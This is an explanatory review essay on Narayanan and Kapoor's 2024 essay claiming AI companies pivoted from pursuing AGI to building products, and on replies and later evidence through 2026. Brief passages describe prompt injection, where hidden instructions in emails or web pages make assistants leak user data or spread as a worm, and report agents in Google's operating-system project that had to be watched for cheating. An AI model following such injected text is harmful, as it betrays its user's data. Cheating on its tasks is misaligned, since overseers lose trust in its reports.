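# "From creating gods to building products": the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay and the replies to it

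## What the essay argued

On 19 August 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. "Creating gods" is their ironic name for the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They claimed that AI companies were moving from that pursuit to ordinary product development, and they welcomed the change. They also listed five problems the companies still had to solve to turn their models into products people would pay for. Writers who expect AGI disagreed, mainly over whether the companies had really changed their aim and whether an AI system that can do a task is close to doing it dependably.

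Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor was a doctoral student. They launched the newsletter in 2022, according to AI Engineer's directory entry *AI Snake Oil*, and renamed it AI as Normal Technology in 2025. *At a glance*, their index of the newsletter, describes the earlier project as calling out dubious and harmful AI applications already in use. They wrote in the essay that they both use chatbots and agents heavily in their daily work. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as booking a trip or editing code.

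Concern about the money going into AI prompted the essay. In June 2024 the bank Goldman Sachs published a research report, *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?*, on the roughly $1 trillion that technology companies and others planned to spend in the coming years on data centres, chips and the power grid, with little to show for it so far. The research blog beSpacific reproduced the summary in its notice *Goldman Sachs*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected only limited gains for the US economy over the next decade, and Goldman's Jim Covello doubted that the technology could solve problems complex enough to justify its cost. Three of Covello's colleagues were more hopeful, but their views got little news coverage. TechCentral.ie, in *Cloud money* (2024), led with the sceptics' view as if it were the bank's and warned that the money might be wasted. Lichtenberg reported in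 *At some point you've got to make money* (2026) that Covello was still asking when the spending would pay off.

Narayanan and Kapoor opened with the same trillion-dollar figure and the same complaint, and noted the growing talk of a bubble. They declined to predict whether it would burst, but set out to explain how the industry had reached that point.

### From two posts to an essay

Narayanan had worked out much of the argument in public over the preceding three months. In a short post of May 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog, he wrote that if one wants large language models (LLMs, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT) to be less about hype and more a building block for everyday tools, the companies' shift from "scaling and AGI dreams" to cost and customer value is "a welcome development".

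Scaling means training ever larger models with ever more data and computing power. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor later wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, the dominant story in the technology world was that scaling would lead to AGI and then to superintelligence. They wrote that those predictions had gradually receded, the change Narayanan was applauding in May.

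The diagnosis came from a July post by Narayanan, which Willison also quoted. The August essay reused much of the post's wording but changed one sentence. In July Narayanan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two start-ups most closely associated with AGI, both seemed to be turning from research labs into something like regular product companies. The August essay said this only of OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Anthropic had been picking up many of the OpenAI researchers and developers who cared more about AGI and felt out of place at OpenAI, although Anthropic too had recognised the need to build products.

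This concession matters more than its place in a subordinate clause suggests, because researchers who care about AGI continue to pursue it when they change employers. The essay also mentions Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, but as product companies that handle AI well or badly, not as companies that gave up on creating gods. Read strictly, the essay shows only OpenAI pivoting and Anthropic partly doing so, which is less than the plural "companies" in its title implies.

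### How the companies went wrong

The essay argues that people quickly found many unexpected uses for ChatGPT, and that its success led developers to get overexcited and underestimate the gap between a demonstration and a product. A product has to work for strangers, not just once for someone who knows what to ask. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as further reading, made much the same diagnosis that summer in *The AI summer*. He suggested that the speed of ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users might have been a trap, since a chatbot looks like a product even where its output is wrong or of no use in that form.

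The developers skipped the search for product-market fit, which a product has when it does something that enough people want and will pay for. Because an LLM will attempt almost anything a user types, they could tell themselves that users would find uses for it and that a prompt could replace a carefully designed feature.

AI companies then made two opposite mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic built models and neglected products. OpenAI, for example, took six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone and eight to release one for Android. Google and Microsoft raced in a panic to put AI into everything without asking which products would benefit, and the resulting features were occasionally useful but more often annoying. Poor testing made matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney, which became notorious in 2023 for threatening users, and Google's Gemini image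 generator, which was ridiculed a year later for its historically inaccurate pictures of people.

The app dates are facts, but they don't prove indifference to products, since a company short of engineers or computing power might have been just as slow. Narayanan and Kapoor offer less evidence for their claim that the do-it-yourself approach of OpenAI and Anthropic drew a disproportionate number of bad actors among the early adopters. They reason that bad actors will take the trouble to adapt a raw technology, while everyday users wait for something easy. A footnote adds that misuse is easier than legitimate use, which requires thought. Both claims may be true, but the essay gives no figures on who the early adopters were.

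The essay's main evidence for the pivot is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The essay says that, human interest aside, the affair was "fundamentally about the company's shift from creating gods to building products". It offers this interpretation in a single sentence and cites no testimony or document to support it. Like the pivot claim as a whole, the interpretation also depends on the assumption that the two aims compete, so that a company doing more of one must be giving up the other.

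The essay treats Apple as the model of how to build AI products properly. Apple had presented Apple Intelligence at its developer conference in June 2024. In *Most AI products are making a familiar mistake*, Breunig (2024) borrowed a description from the writer John Gruber and saw Apple Intelligence as a set of new features for existing products more than as anything new in itself. Breunig thought Apple was following its old method of starting from what people already do and asking how the technology could improve it. Narayanan had already praised Apple in July, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarized his post in *AI #73: Openly Evil AI* (2024). In August, Narayanan and Kapoor called the approach slow and thoughtful, and guessed that it would force Google and Microsoft to change.

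The praise for Apple has not held up. Apple had a sound idea of where AI belongs in a phone, but that apparently wasn't enough to get the product built. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, a later review of the large technology companies' positions, calls Apple Intelligence a "debacle" and places Apple nowhere near the cutting edge in models or products.

### Why the pivot would be good

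The essay's title calls the shift to products "Good", but the text does little to defend that verdict directly. Most of its analysis supports a narrower conclusion, that companies hoping to earn back their investment should build things people want. A product can make commercial sense without benefiting the public, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests. They describe Meta's plan as using AI to create content and engagement on advertising-funded social media platforms, which they find reasonable as business but "double-edged" for society.

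Still, the May post and the essay together suggest a better argument. A company that depends on customers has to find out what people need, so LLMs end up in tools that improve ordinary work. Hype is harder to sustain because paying customers notice when a tool fails, whereas nobody can check a promise about AGI until the promised date. A company that takes its users seriously would also test its products before release and avoid another failure like Sydney.

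The point about testing is the weak one. Microsoft and Google were product companies long before they released those two systems, and they rushed because they were racing to get AI into their products. Their failures are evidence against careless product work, but hardly against pursuing AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't ask what the world would lose if companies stopped pursuing AGI, or what danger it might avoid. They could skip this question because they didn't think companies were about to succeed. In June they had published *AI scaling myths*, subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when", and in the essay they dismiss forecasts of rapid capability growth as trend extrapolation and sloppy thinking. Readers who share those doubts give up very little by welcoming the pivot, but the essay omits the main consideration for anyone who thinks AGI is near.

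### The five challenges

The second half of the essay lists five problems that companies would now have to solve in consumer AI products: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. It leaves out matters such as environmental impact and training on copyrighted work, which do not affect the user's experience. Cost limits how much of a conversation a chatbot can keep track of and how often a system can retry a task. On reliability, an AI travel agent that books the right destination nine times in ten would not be good enough for customers to trust.

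Privacy had been a smaller worry for LLMs than for earlier kinds of machine learning, because LLMs train mostly on public sources such as web pages and books, while the earlier systems often trained on browsing histories or medical records. Assistants bring the worry back in two ways, one of which is training. Training on real emails would help a model write good ones, but these emails can be far more sensitive than anything people type into a chat window. Narayanan and Kapoor found the companies' policies vague on whether this was happening. Google, for instance, stated in one place that it trained its AI models on publicly available information, and in another that it might use private data such as emails to improve its services and develop new ones. The two statements are compatible if Google trains the general model on public text and then adjusts it on private data for a particular job,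 such as answering email automatically.

AI assistants also raise privacy concerns when people use them, because they need access to personal data to be useful, whatever data they were trained on. Microsoft announced a feature that would take screenshots every few seconds to give its AI a memory of the user's activity, but backed down after an outcry. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that keeping the data on the device settles the matter. They cite Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who argues that fraud detection running on a phone makes constant surveillance seem normal, and that others could use the same technology for more oppressive ends.

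Their remarks on privacy also conflict with the title, because they imply that the pivot would discourage at least one good practice. Anthropic was the only company they knew to have promised not to train on users' data without explicit permission. They called the promise admirable and predicted that it would put Anthropic at a disadvantage if the company embraced products more fully.

They group three kinds of trouble under safety and security, including accidental failures and deliberate misuse. They consider accidental failures, such as the biases in Gemini's images, fixable. They don't think a developer can design a model to prevent deliberate misuse, such as voice cloning and deepfakes. They had argued this in a March 2024 essay. Its subtitle, as given in the index, compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They therefore think that the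 defences must sit mainly downstream of the model, and that companies will go on getting bad press.

Narayanan and Kapoor worried most about hacking, because the companies seemed to pay it the least attention. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. This can leak the user's data. In the worst case, it could produce a worm, a message that tricks one person's assistant into doing harm and sending copies of the message to other people's assistants. Researchers had demonstrated such weaknesses in products already on sale, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no worm in the wild. They could not tell whether the clumsy defences were working or too few people used assistants to make an attack worthwhile.

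The user interface is a challenge because somebody has to catch the system's mistakes. Chatbot users can easily ask for another answer or pick the best of several. A wrongly booked flight costs money, so the user needs a chance to step in beforehand, but an agent that asks for approval at every step is annoying. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine AI in a pair of glasses that detects when its wearer is staring at a sign in a foreign language and speaks without being asked. They think much of the promise of generative AI lies in uses like this, but speech leaves even less room for error because there is no screen on which to compare alternatives. Most of this difficulty comes from unreliability. Travellers might still want to approve a flight before paying, but an agent that never booked the wrong one would need far less supervision.

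### "A decade or more"

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that overcoming the five challenges, and then spreading AI into the products, workflows and habits of organisations and people, should take a decade or more, not a year or two. Enthusiasts expect large social and economic effects soon because models are improving rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even if models do improve rapidly, developers will make slow progress on the five challenges because these are "sociotechnical and not purely technical". Organisations will then have to fit AI into what they already do, and train staff to use it productively and avoid its pitfalls.

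The label "sociotechnical" fits some of the challenges better than others. Privacy depends on law, custom and what people will tolerate. Cost is largely an engineering matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it may soon stop being a serious concern in most applications. The case for slowness is strongest for diffusion, though they offer no data to support it. Evans did, citing a Morgan Stanley survey in which 30% of big companies' chief information officers did not expect to deploy anything before 2026. He also noted that a typical software sale to a large organisation took longer than the time since ChatGPT's launch.

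The essay gives no calculation for its figure of a decade. It also assumes that better models would not eliminate much of the slow work, for example by needing less integration or staff training. The forecast runs until at least 2034, although the "year or two" that the essay contrasted with it had passed by August 2026. Narayanan has kept to the general view. In UMass CICS's notice of a later talk, *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan*, he distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption, and predicts that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they prove transformative.

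## How writers who expect AGI replied

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and expects its capabilities to improve greatly, gave the fullest reply. He answered Narayanan's post in July 2024 and the essay itself that September. There seem to be few other direct replies. Most readers who commented under the essay in AI as Normal Technology praised it, though one complained that pundits were pivoting "to not thinking about the future". In *AI Snake Oil Hisses at AI* (2024), ArnoldIT wondered whether Google, which had just put AI into a phone, thought the same way. The larger argument came in 2025, after Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in a paper.

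### Building the model first

Narayanan blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for neglecting products, but Mowshowitz thought they had chosen well. They lacked the big technology companies' connections, so chasing quick revenue from products made little sense for them, and a smart enough model makes almost any product quick to build. His example was Artifacts, a feature that lets Anthropic's Claude show a document or a small program beside the chat, which he guessed Anthropic had made remarkably quickly. On this view, features were arriving in mid-2024 because the models had only just become good enough to support them.

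He also defended Google and Microsoft. He argued that by shipping early they learned faster, gathered data and gave people a lot of useful help, while Apple had shipped nothing and had demonstrated only obvious, easy features. He was more accurate about Apple than Narayanan and Kapoor were. His other evidence is weak. He guessed at the speed of Artifacts, and the shareholder satisfaction he cited reflects what investors hoped for, which is a poor guide to whether the products were good.

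Another passage in the same issue seems at odds with this defence. Mowshowitz wrote that a superior model adds little in most business uses, because most of what people then wanted from AI was "relatively dumb", and that reliability matters. He made an exception for agents, but wanted robust testing before he trusted one. Much of this is close to Narayanan's view. The two passages are compatible if smarter models are valuable mainly for future products, which is probably what Mowshowitz meant. Commenting on OpenAI's five-stage picture of AI progress, he argued that a model with human-level problem-solving would need only a little more work to become an effective agent.

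### Products on the way to AGI

In September Mowshowitz rejected the claim that AI companies had pivoted from creating gods to building products. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "absolutely still focused on creating Gods" and sold products because early versions of those gods had become good enough to sell. The only pivot he saw was towards greater carelessness about safety.

His best point is that selling products need not conflict with pursuing AGI. Sales can pay for larger models, and larger models improve what a company sells. A company would then launch more and more products whether it was pursuing AGI or had given it up, so product launches alone cannot show which it is doing.

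He was less careful with the essay's text. He put "realized their mistakes" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the essay. It is a fair paraphrase, since Narayanan and Kapoor did write that the companies had made mistakes and "have been trying to correct them". He also overlooked their concession about Anthropic's recruits from OpenAI, which would have helped his case.

Mowshowitz gave no evidence for the charge of carelessness at that point. Elsewhere in the same issue he welcomed an agreement by OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government's AI Safety Institute review their major new models before release. His July issue came closer to supporting the charge. It discussed whistleblowers who had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements stopped staff from reporting wrongdoing. One reader, though, suspected that OpenAI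 had merely left out a standard exemption, as many firms do.

### Privacy, security and the interface

Mowshowitz addressed all five of the essay's challenges. He dismissed the concern about cost because prices were falling so fast, and he expected AI assistants to be as reliable as human ones soon.

On privacy, he noted that people already trust companies with nearly everything. He kept his own drafts with Substack and essentially all his data with Google. Whittaker's warning about software that keeps data on the device baffled him. He wrote that processing data on the device protects people better than existing technology does. He added that a human assistant would need the same information, and that criminals or courts could force that person to reveal it too.

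A reader defended Whittaker in the comments and made the stronger argument. Mowshowitz had answered a worry about outsiders breaking in, but Whittaker was objecting to software that works against the device's owner, wherever it runs. The reader thought she probably had in mind Apple's proposal to search the photos on people's phones and flag suspicious ones, which would have kept the photos on the phone but sent the results elsewhere. In the same way, software that detects fraud against a phone's owner could later look for fraud by the owner, and would then have to report that person or restrict what they could do. By 2026 people were connecting assistants to their email and shopping accounts, so her objection now applies to far more than photos.

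Mowshowitz called the safety and security category confused, complaining that Narayanan and Kapoor lumped self-copying worms together with biased pictures because they couldn't or wouldn't admit that AI might cause a catastrophe. They treated the problems separately and allowed that catastrophic hacks were possible. The two sides were close on the practical problem. Mowshowitz regarded prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) as the main hard problem for many uses. In July he had discussed a bot that haggled with customers over the price of a mattress. A screenshot of a user outwitting it was fake, and the seller had capped the discount in ordinary code. He concluded that companies should use such bots only where that kind of check is enough, which amounts to the essay's advice to put defences downstream of the model.

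By 2026 the argument over security had widened to include attacks that people carry out with AI's help. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. He thought cyber and biological risks justified the government keeping some AI products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that governments would do better to strengthen defences across society.

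Mowshowitz thought spoken English was in many ways the best possible interface and in other ways a terrible one. Sensible owners of Alexa or Siri learn the few commands that work and give up on the rest. He expected AI applications to follow the same pattern, with a growing list of things that work, until the models got much smarter. He thought the talking assistant that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined was nearly there, since Google's new phone and Apple Intelligence were due within weeks and Google had already demonstrated the glasses. In 2026 the harder interface problem is supervising agents that run for a long time. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's account of a team of agents that built an operating system, and found that Google had needed software to restart stuck agents and another agent to catch cheating.

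### Do sceptics assume that progress will stop?

Mowshowitz opened his September issue with the disagreement he saw behind most of these disputes. He wrote that anyone who expects AI to improve greatly will expect it to eventually manage any particular task, such as making art or doing all of a programmer's work. People who deny this, he wrote, are often assuming that general capabilities will soon level off, usually without noticing. In July he had made a similar but harsher complaint about economists. He wrote that most people who model AI's impact assume it won't improve further, and that when a new ability appears, they accept it and go back to assuming that nothing else will change.

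Mowshowitz held to this reading even when the other side denied it. Ajeya Cotra, who studies how the world could prepare for very powerful AI, argued with the writer Timothy Lee over whether people would ever put AI systems in charge of companies. Lee did not think capabilities were the central issue between them, but Mowshowitz was confident that they were.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that capabilities would keep rising quickly, but they had argued for that view openly, so they are unlikely to have held it without noticing. Their forecast also didn't depend on it. They wrote that the obstacles they described would remain "even if AI capability does improve rapidly". Mowshowitz had predicted that a lot would change once people saw GPT-5 or a model of its class, but many people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor could have used the disappointment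 to claim that capabilities had reached a plateau. Instead, in their guide to their thesis the next month, in AI as Normal Technology, they told new converts that a weak release was no reason to agree with them. They expected slow effects "not because capabilities will hit a wall", but because the later steps take time. They presented GPT-5 as a good example of the shift from models to products, because it chose automatically between fast answers and slower "thinking" ones that hardly anyone had been selecting by hand.

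The charge misdescribes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though a narrower version of it holds. They wrote the essay with a tool in mind, which somebody has to build into a product and teach the staff to use. An AI that "improves rapidly" might be a better tool of this kind, but it might also be more like a new colleague, who learns the job, notices mistakes and asks when in doubt. The five challenges would hold back the tool for years but the colleague much less, since firms hire people all the time without redesigning their software around them.

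### The speed limit

Cotra put something like this objection to Narayanan in April 2025, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk. The conversation began with Narayanan's claim that the outside world slows AI development down. He argued that a system learns to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks in organisations. Its developers have to wait for those cases to turn up, and few customers want it to practise on them. The consequences of a mistake matter too. Narayanan found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents, partly because a research tool only writes a report and doesn't take costly actions.

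Cotra's alternative was transfer, where skill gained in one field carries over to another. She suggested that a model that had practised ten million times on video games might then learn a lawyer's work from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. The numbers were only illustrative, but Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would count against his view. He said the same of a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had produced mostly in a lab, and of a general assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send email and book flights well enough for him to want it. He would also change his mind substantially if records from inside the AI companies showed staff deferring to AI across broad areas of work.

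Narayanan and Cotra disagreed about why agents were still unreliable. Narayanan saw no sign that more computing power alone would fix the problem. Cotra suspected that models were still below human level in one or two abilities, chiefly noticing their own errors and learning from little data, and that they could quickly become reliable once they had those abilities. Narayanan granted that closing the gap need not take long, but he thought it probably would.

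Cotra and Narayanan hardly disagreed about the companies' aims. Cotra described the firms as building "minimum viable products while pursuing AGI", with just enough product work to keep investors excited. Narayanan agreed, and said that some executives had stated this strategy explicitly. His only reservation was that the market had forced the companies, perhaps reluctantly, to put far more effort into products than they had hoped. This doesn't fit the essay's title, because companies that take on product work reluctantly while still pursuing AGI have not pivoted away from it.

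### How fast AI spreads

*AI as Normal Technology*, a paper Narayanan and Kapoor published the same month, replaced the essay's list of challenges with a chain of four stages, each with its own speed limits. In his slides on the paper, which have the same title, Narayanan illustrated the stages with programming. Language models are the capability, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, habits and institutions change, and his example was extreme personalisation. Faster progress in models shortens only the first stage.

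The AI Futures Project, which had written AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability, replied later in 2025. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of evidence. They had pointed to fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where most prediction tools still use decades-old statistical methods, and to a hospital alert for sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures team answered that hospitals are cautious buyers and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without the hospital purchasing anything or training anyone. The adopters who matter most in their scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military.

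The AI Futures team also disputed the speed limit. Developers have worked on self-driving cars for two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The team thought this showed that present systems learn inefficiently from data, and expected that to improve. This is a good answer to the claim that the world imposes a fixed delay, but it doesn't show that the improvement is close. The teenager has also already spent some sixteen years learning how the physical world behaves.

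The two camps also disagreed about how much people were already using AI. The AI Futures team cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI for something, often transcribing notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably asked different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also insisted on distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. They are right, and many charts of record-breaking adoption therefore mean little. But the distinction does not rebut the claim that a few heavy users inside AI companies could matter more than everybody else.

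The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly does not cover criminals either, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their 2026 reply to Thompson. An attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. Cotra had raised the same problem a year earlier, observing that regulation and customers' preferences would not hold back harmful uses as they do helpful ones.

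Mowshowitz never expected everyone to adopt AI at once. In September 2024 Cotra asked what percentage of Americans would say, in August 2026, that an agent had done at least an hour's useful work for them in the past month. Mowshowitz settled on high single digits. A later critique, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), makes many of the same points as the AI Futures reply, and suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be why it is popular, but it doesn't affect whether the thesis is correct.

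### What both sides would sign

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the AI 2027 authors in a statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. At a workshop that July, he and members of both camps had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and been surprised to find none. None of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

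They also agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They therefore grant much of Mowshowitz's point, since a sufficiently capable AI would get past the obstacles. But they deny that anyone can build one in a lab by enlarging language models. They think it would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. The dispute is therefore about capabilities, as Mowshowitz maintained, but more about how AI acquires them than whether they level off.

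AI 2027 expected automated AI research to speed up AI progress dramatically, but its writers' median dates for strong AGI had slipped by two to four years since April, to 2030, 2033 and 2035. Everyone who signed the joint statement, including Narayanan and Kapoor, agreed that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were explicitly planning to automate their own jobs, including AI research, as fast as possible. Regular product companies do not usually have such a plan.

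## Did the companies turn away from AGI?

By December 2026 AI companies had indisputably turned towards products and customers, so the claim that they pivoted depends on whether they also turned away from AGI. A company that had turned away would no longer name AGI as its goal. It would move money and computing power from research to serving customers, reorganise around its products, and sell its best models where that was safe.

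### What they said they wanted

Five months after the essay, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any person. He added that the company loved its products but was "here for the glorious future". In October 2025 he set dates for an AI that could do the work of a research intern (September 2026) and for a fully automated AI researcher (March 2028).

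Meta and Microsoft did the opposite of what the essay described. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he wrote that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. The next month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team.

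Anthropic uses grand words more sparingly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The business plan is more revealing, since a company that only made careful products could state the same purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The passage is better evidence because investors can sue over a misleading filing and because, he thinks, the company tried to sound as normal as it could.

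Blog posts deserve less trust, because talk of superintelligence attracts money and staff. Companies' use of the terms has also been changing. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, and Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is an assistant that knows its user well, which is closer to a consumer product than to a god. The statements rule out an announced turn away from AGI, but evidence of an unannounced one would have to come from other sources.

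### The board crisis and the organisation chart

Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the OpenAI board crisis to the shift towards products. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a different account in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

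That is a complaint about honesty and management, and a board could make it about the head of any company. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse without Altman, the director Helen Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with the company's mission. But she was talking about whether OpenAI should survive, and nothing in the testimony indicates that the directors removed Altman for preferring products to AGI.

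Sutskever is only one witness, and much of his memo relied on what Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had told him. He had also changed sides within days and called for Altman's return. Still, even imperfect testimony is better evidence than the essay's unsupported interpretation. Sutskever's next move fits the essay better, because he left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. As Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed, some of the people who wanted AGI without the products did leave.

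The people who stayed built a product company alongside the laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its applications business, and Altman said this would free him to concentrate on research, computing power and safety. This suggests he had not lost interest in AGI, since he would then more likely have kept the products and delegated the research.

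Anthropic has arranged its ownership so that shareholders could not easily force it to change direction. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the share sale, and a trust with no financial stake will choose four of the seven directors. This control lets the founders pursue an unprofitable aim, but it doesn't establish that they have one.

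### Where the money and computing power went

The best numbers in favour of the pivot come from OpenAI's spending on computing power. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. Research and training therefore took nearly three quarters of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

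Little of the research money went into the models people could use, and much of the rest went to experiments. The final training run of GPT-4.5, one of the largest models OpenAI trained in that period, cost about $1.2 billion by Epoch AI's highest estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price.

Customers' share of OpenAI's computing power appears to have risen from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing that year. In a study of whether AI companies can make a profit, Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference between August and December. Revenue for the whole year was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If inference cost the same per dollar of revenue all year,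 OpenAI spent nearly $9 billion on it, about as much as on research computing.

That is a large shift towards products, but OpenAI's research also nearly doubled, so the company still looks like a research laboratory, though it now has many customers.

OpenAI seems to have put customers ahead of scaling in at least one case, GPT-5. It trained the model with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have used more if it had been willing to wait, but probably chose not to because of market pressure. A company that put scaling above everything else would have waited. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to return to using more computing power.

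Outsiders cannot make the same calculation for Anthropic. The company reports a single figure for computing and infrastructure, $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Sacra, an investment research firm, points out that this covers more than serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic does not disclose how much text its models process for customers or what that costs. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion by November. That sum could pay for serving an enormous number of customers or for training enormous models, and Anthropic presumably intends to do both.

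The accounts do show that product revenue covered nearly all of Anthropic's pursuit of AGI in 2026, but only part of OpenAI's in 2025. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over those nine months and lost $1.3 billion on operations, so its customers covered nearly all its costs, including research. OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, more than two and a half times its revenue, and investors made up the difference.

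### What they sold and what they kept

The companies have become better at selling products. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported that week. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts its user has connected. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by late October, Zuckerberg told investors, about six weeks after people could first open one. Not everyone who opens an account necessarily uses it, but Dots and Muse are the consumer assistants that the essay's five challenges were about. Anthropic does better with businesses. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

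Cotra's phrase of April 2025, "minimum viable products", no longer fits a company with $17 billion of sales in a quarter.

Meanwhile, the companies kept their strongest models internal. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported. At the end of November Anthropic published four papers on cryptography that drew on an internal Claude model, according to The Record. Neither project had an obvious customer, but both were good publicity, and an unreleased model may be next year's product, which weakens this as evidence against the pivot. It does show that the companies still devote their best systems to research for its own sake, which a business concerned only with cost and customers would have trouble justifying.

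Research on AI itself is the more important use. Fortune (2026), citing a post by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though, because a model can easily write more than anyone needs.

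To find a better measure, staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

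The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

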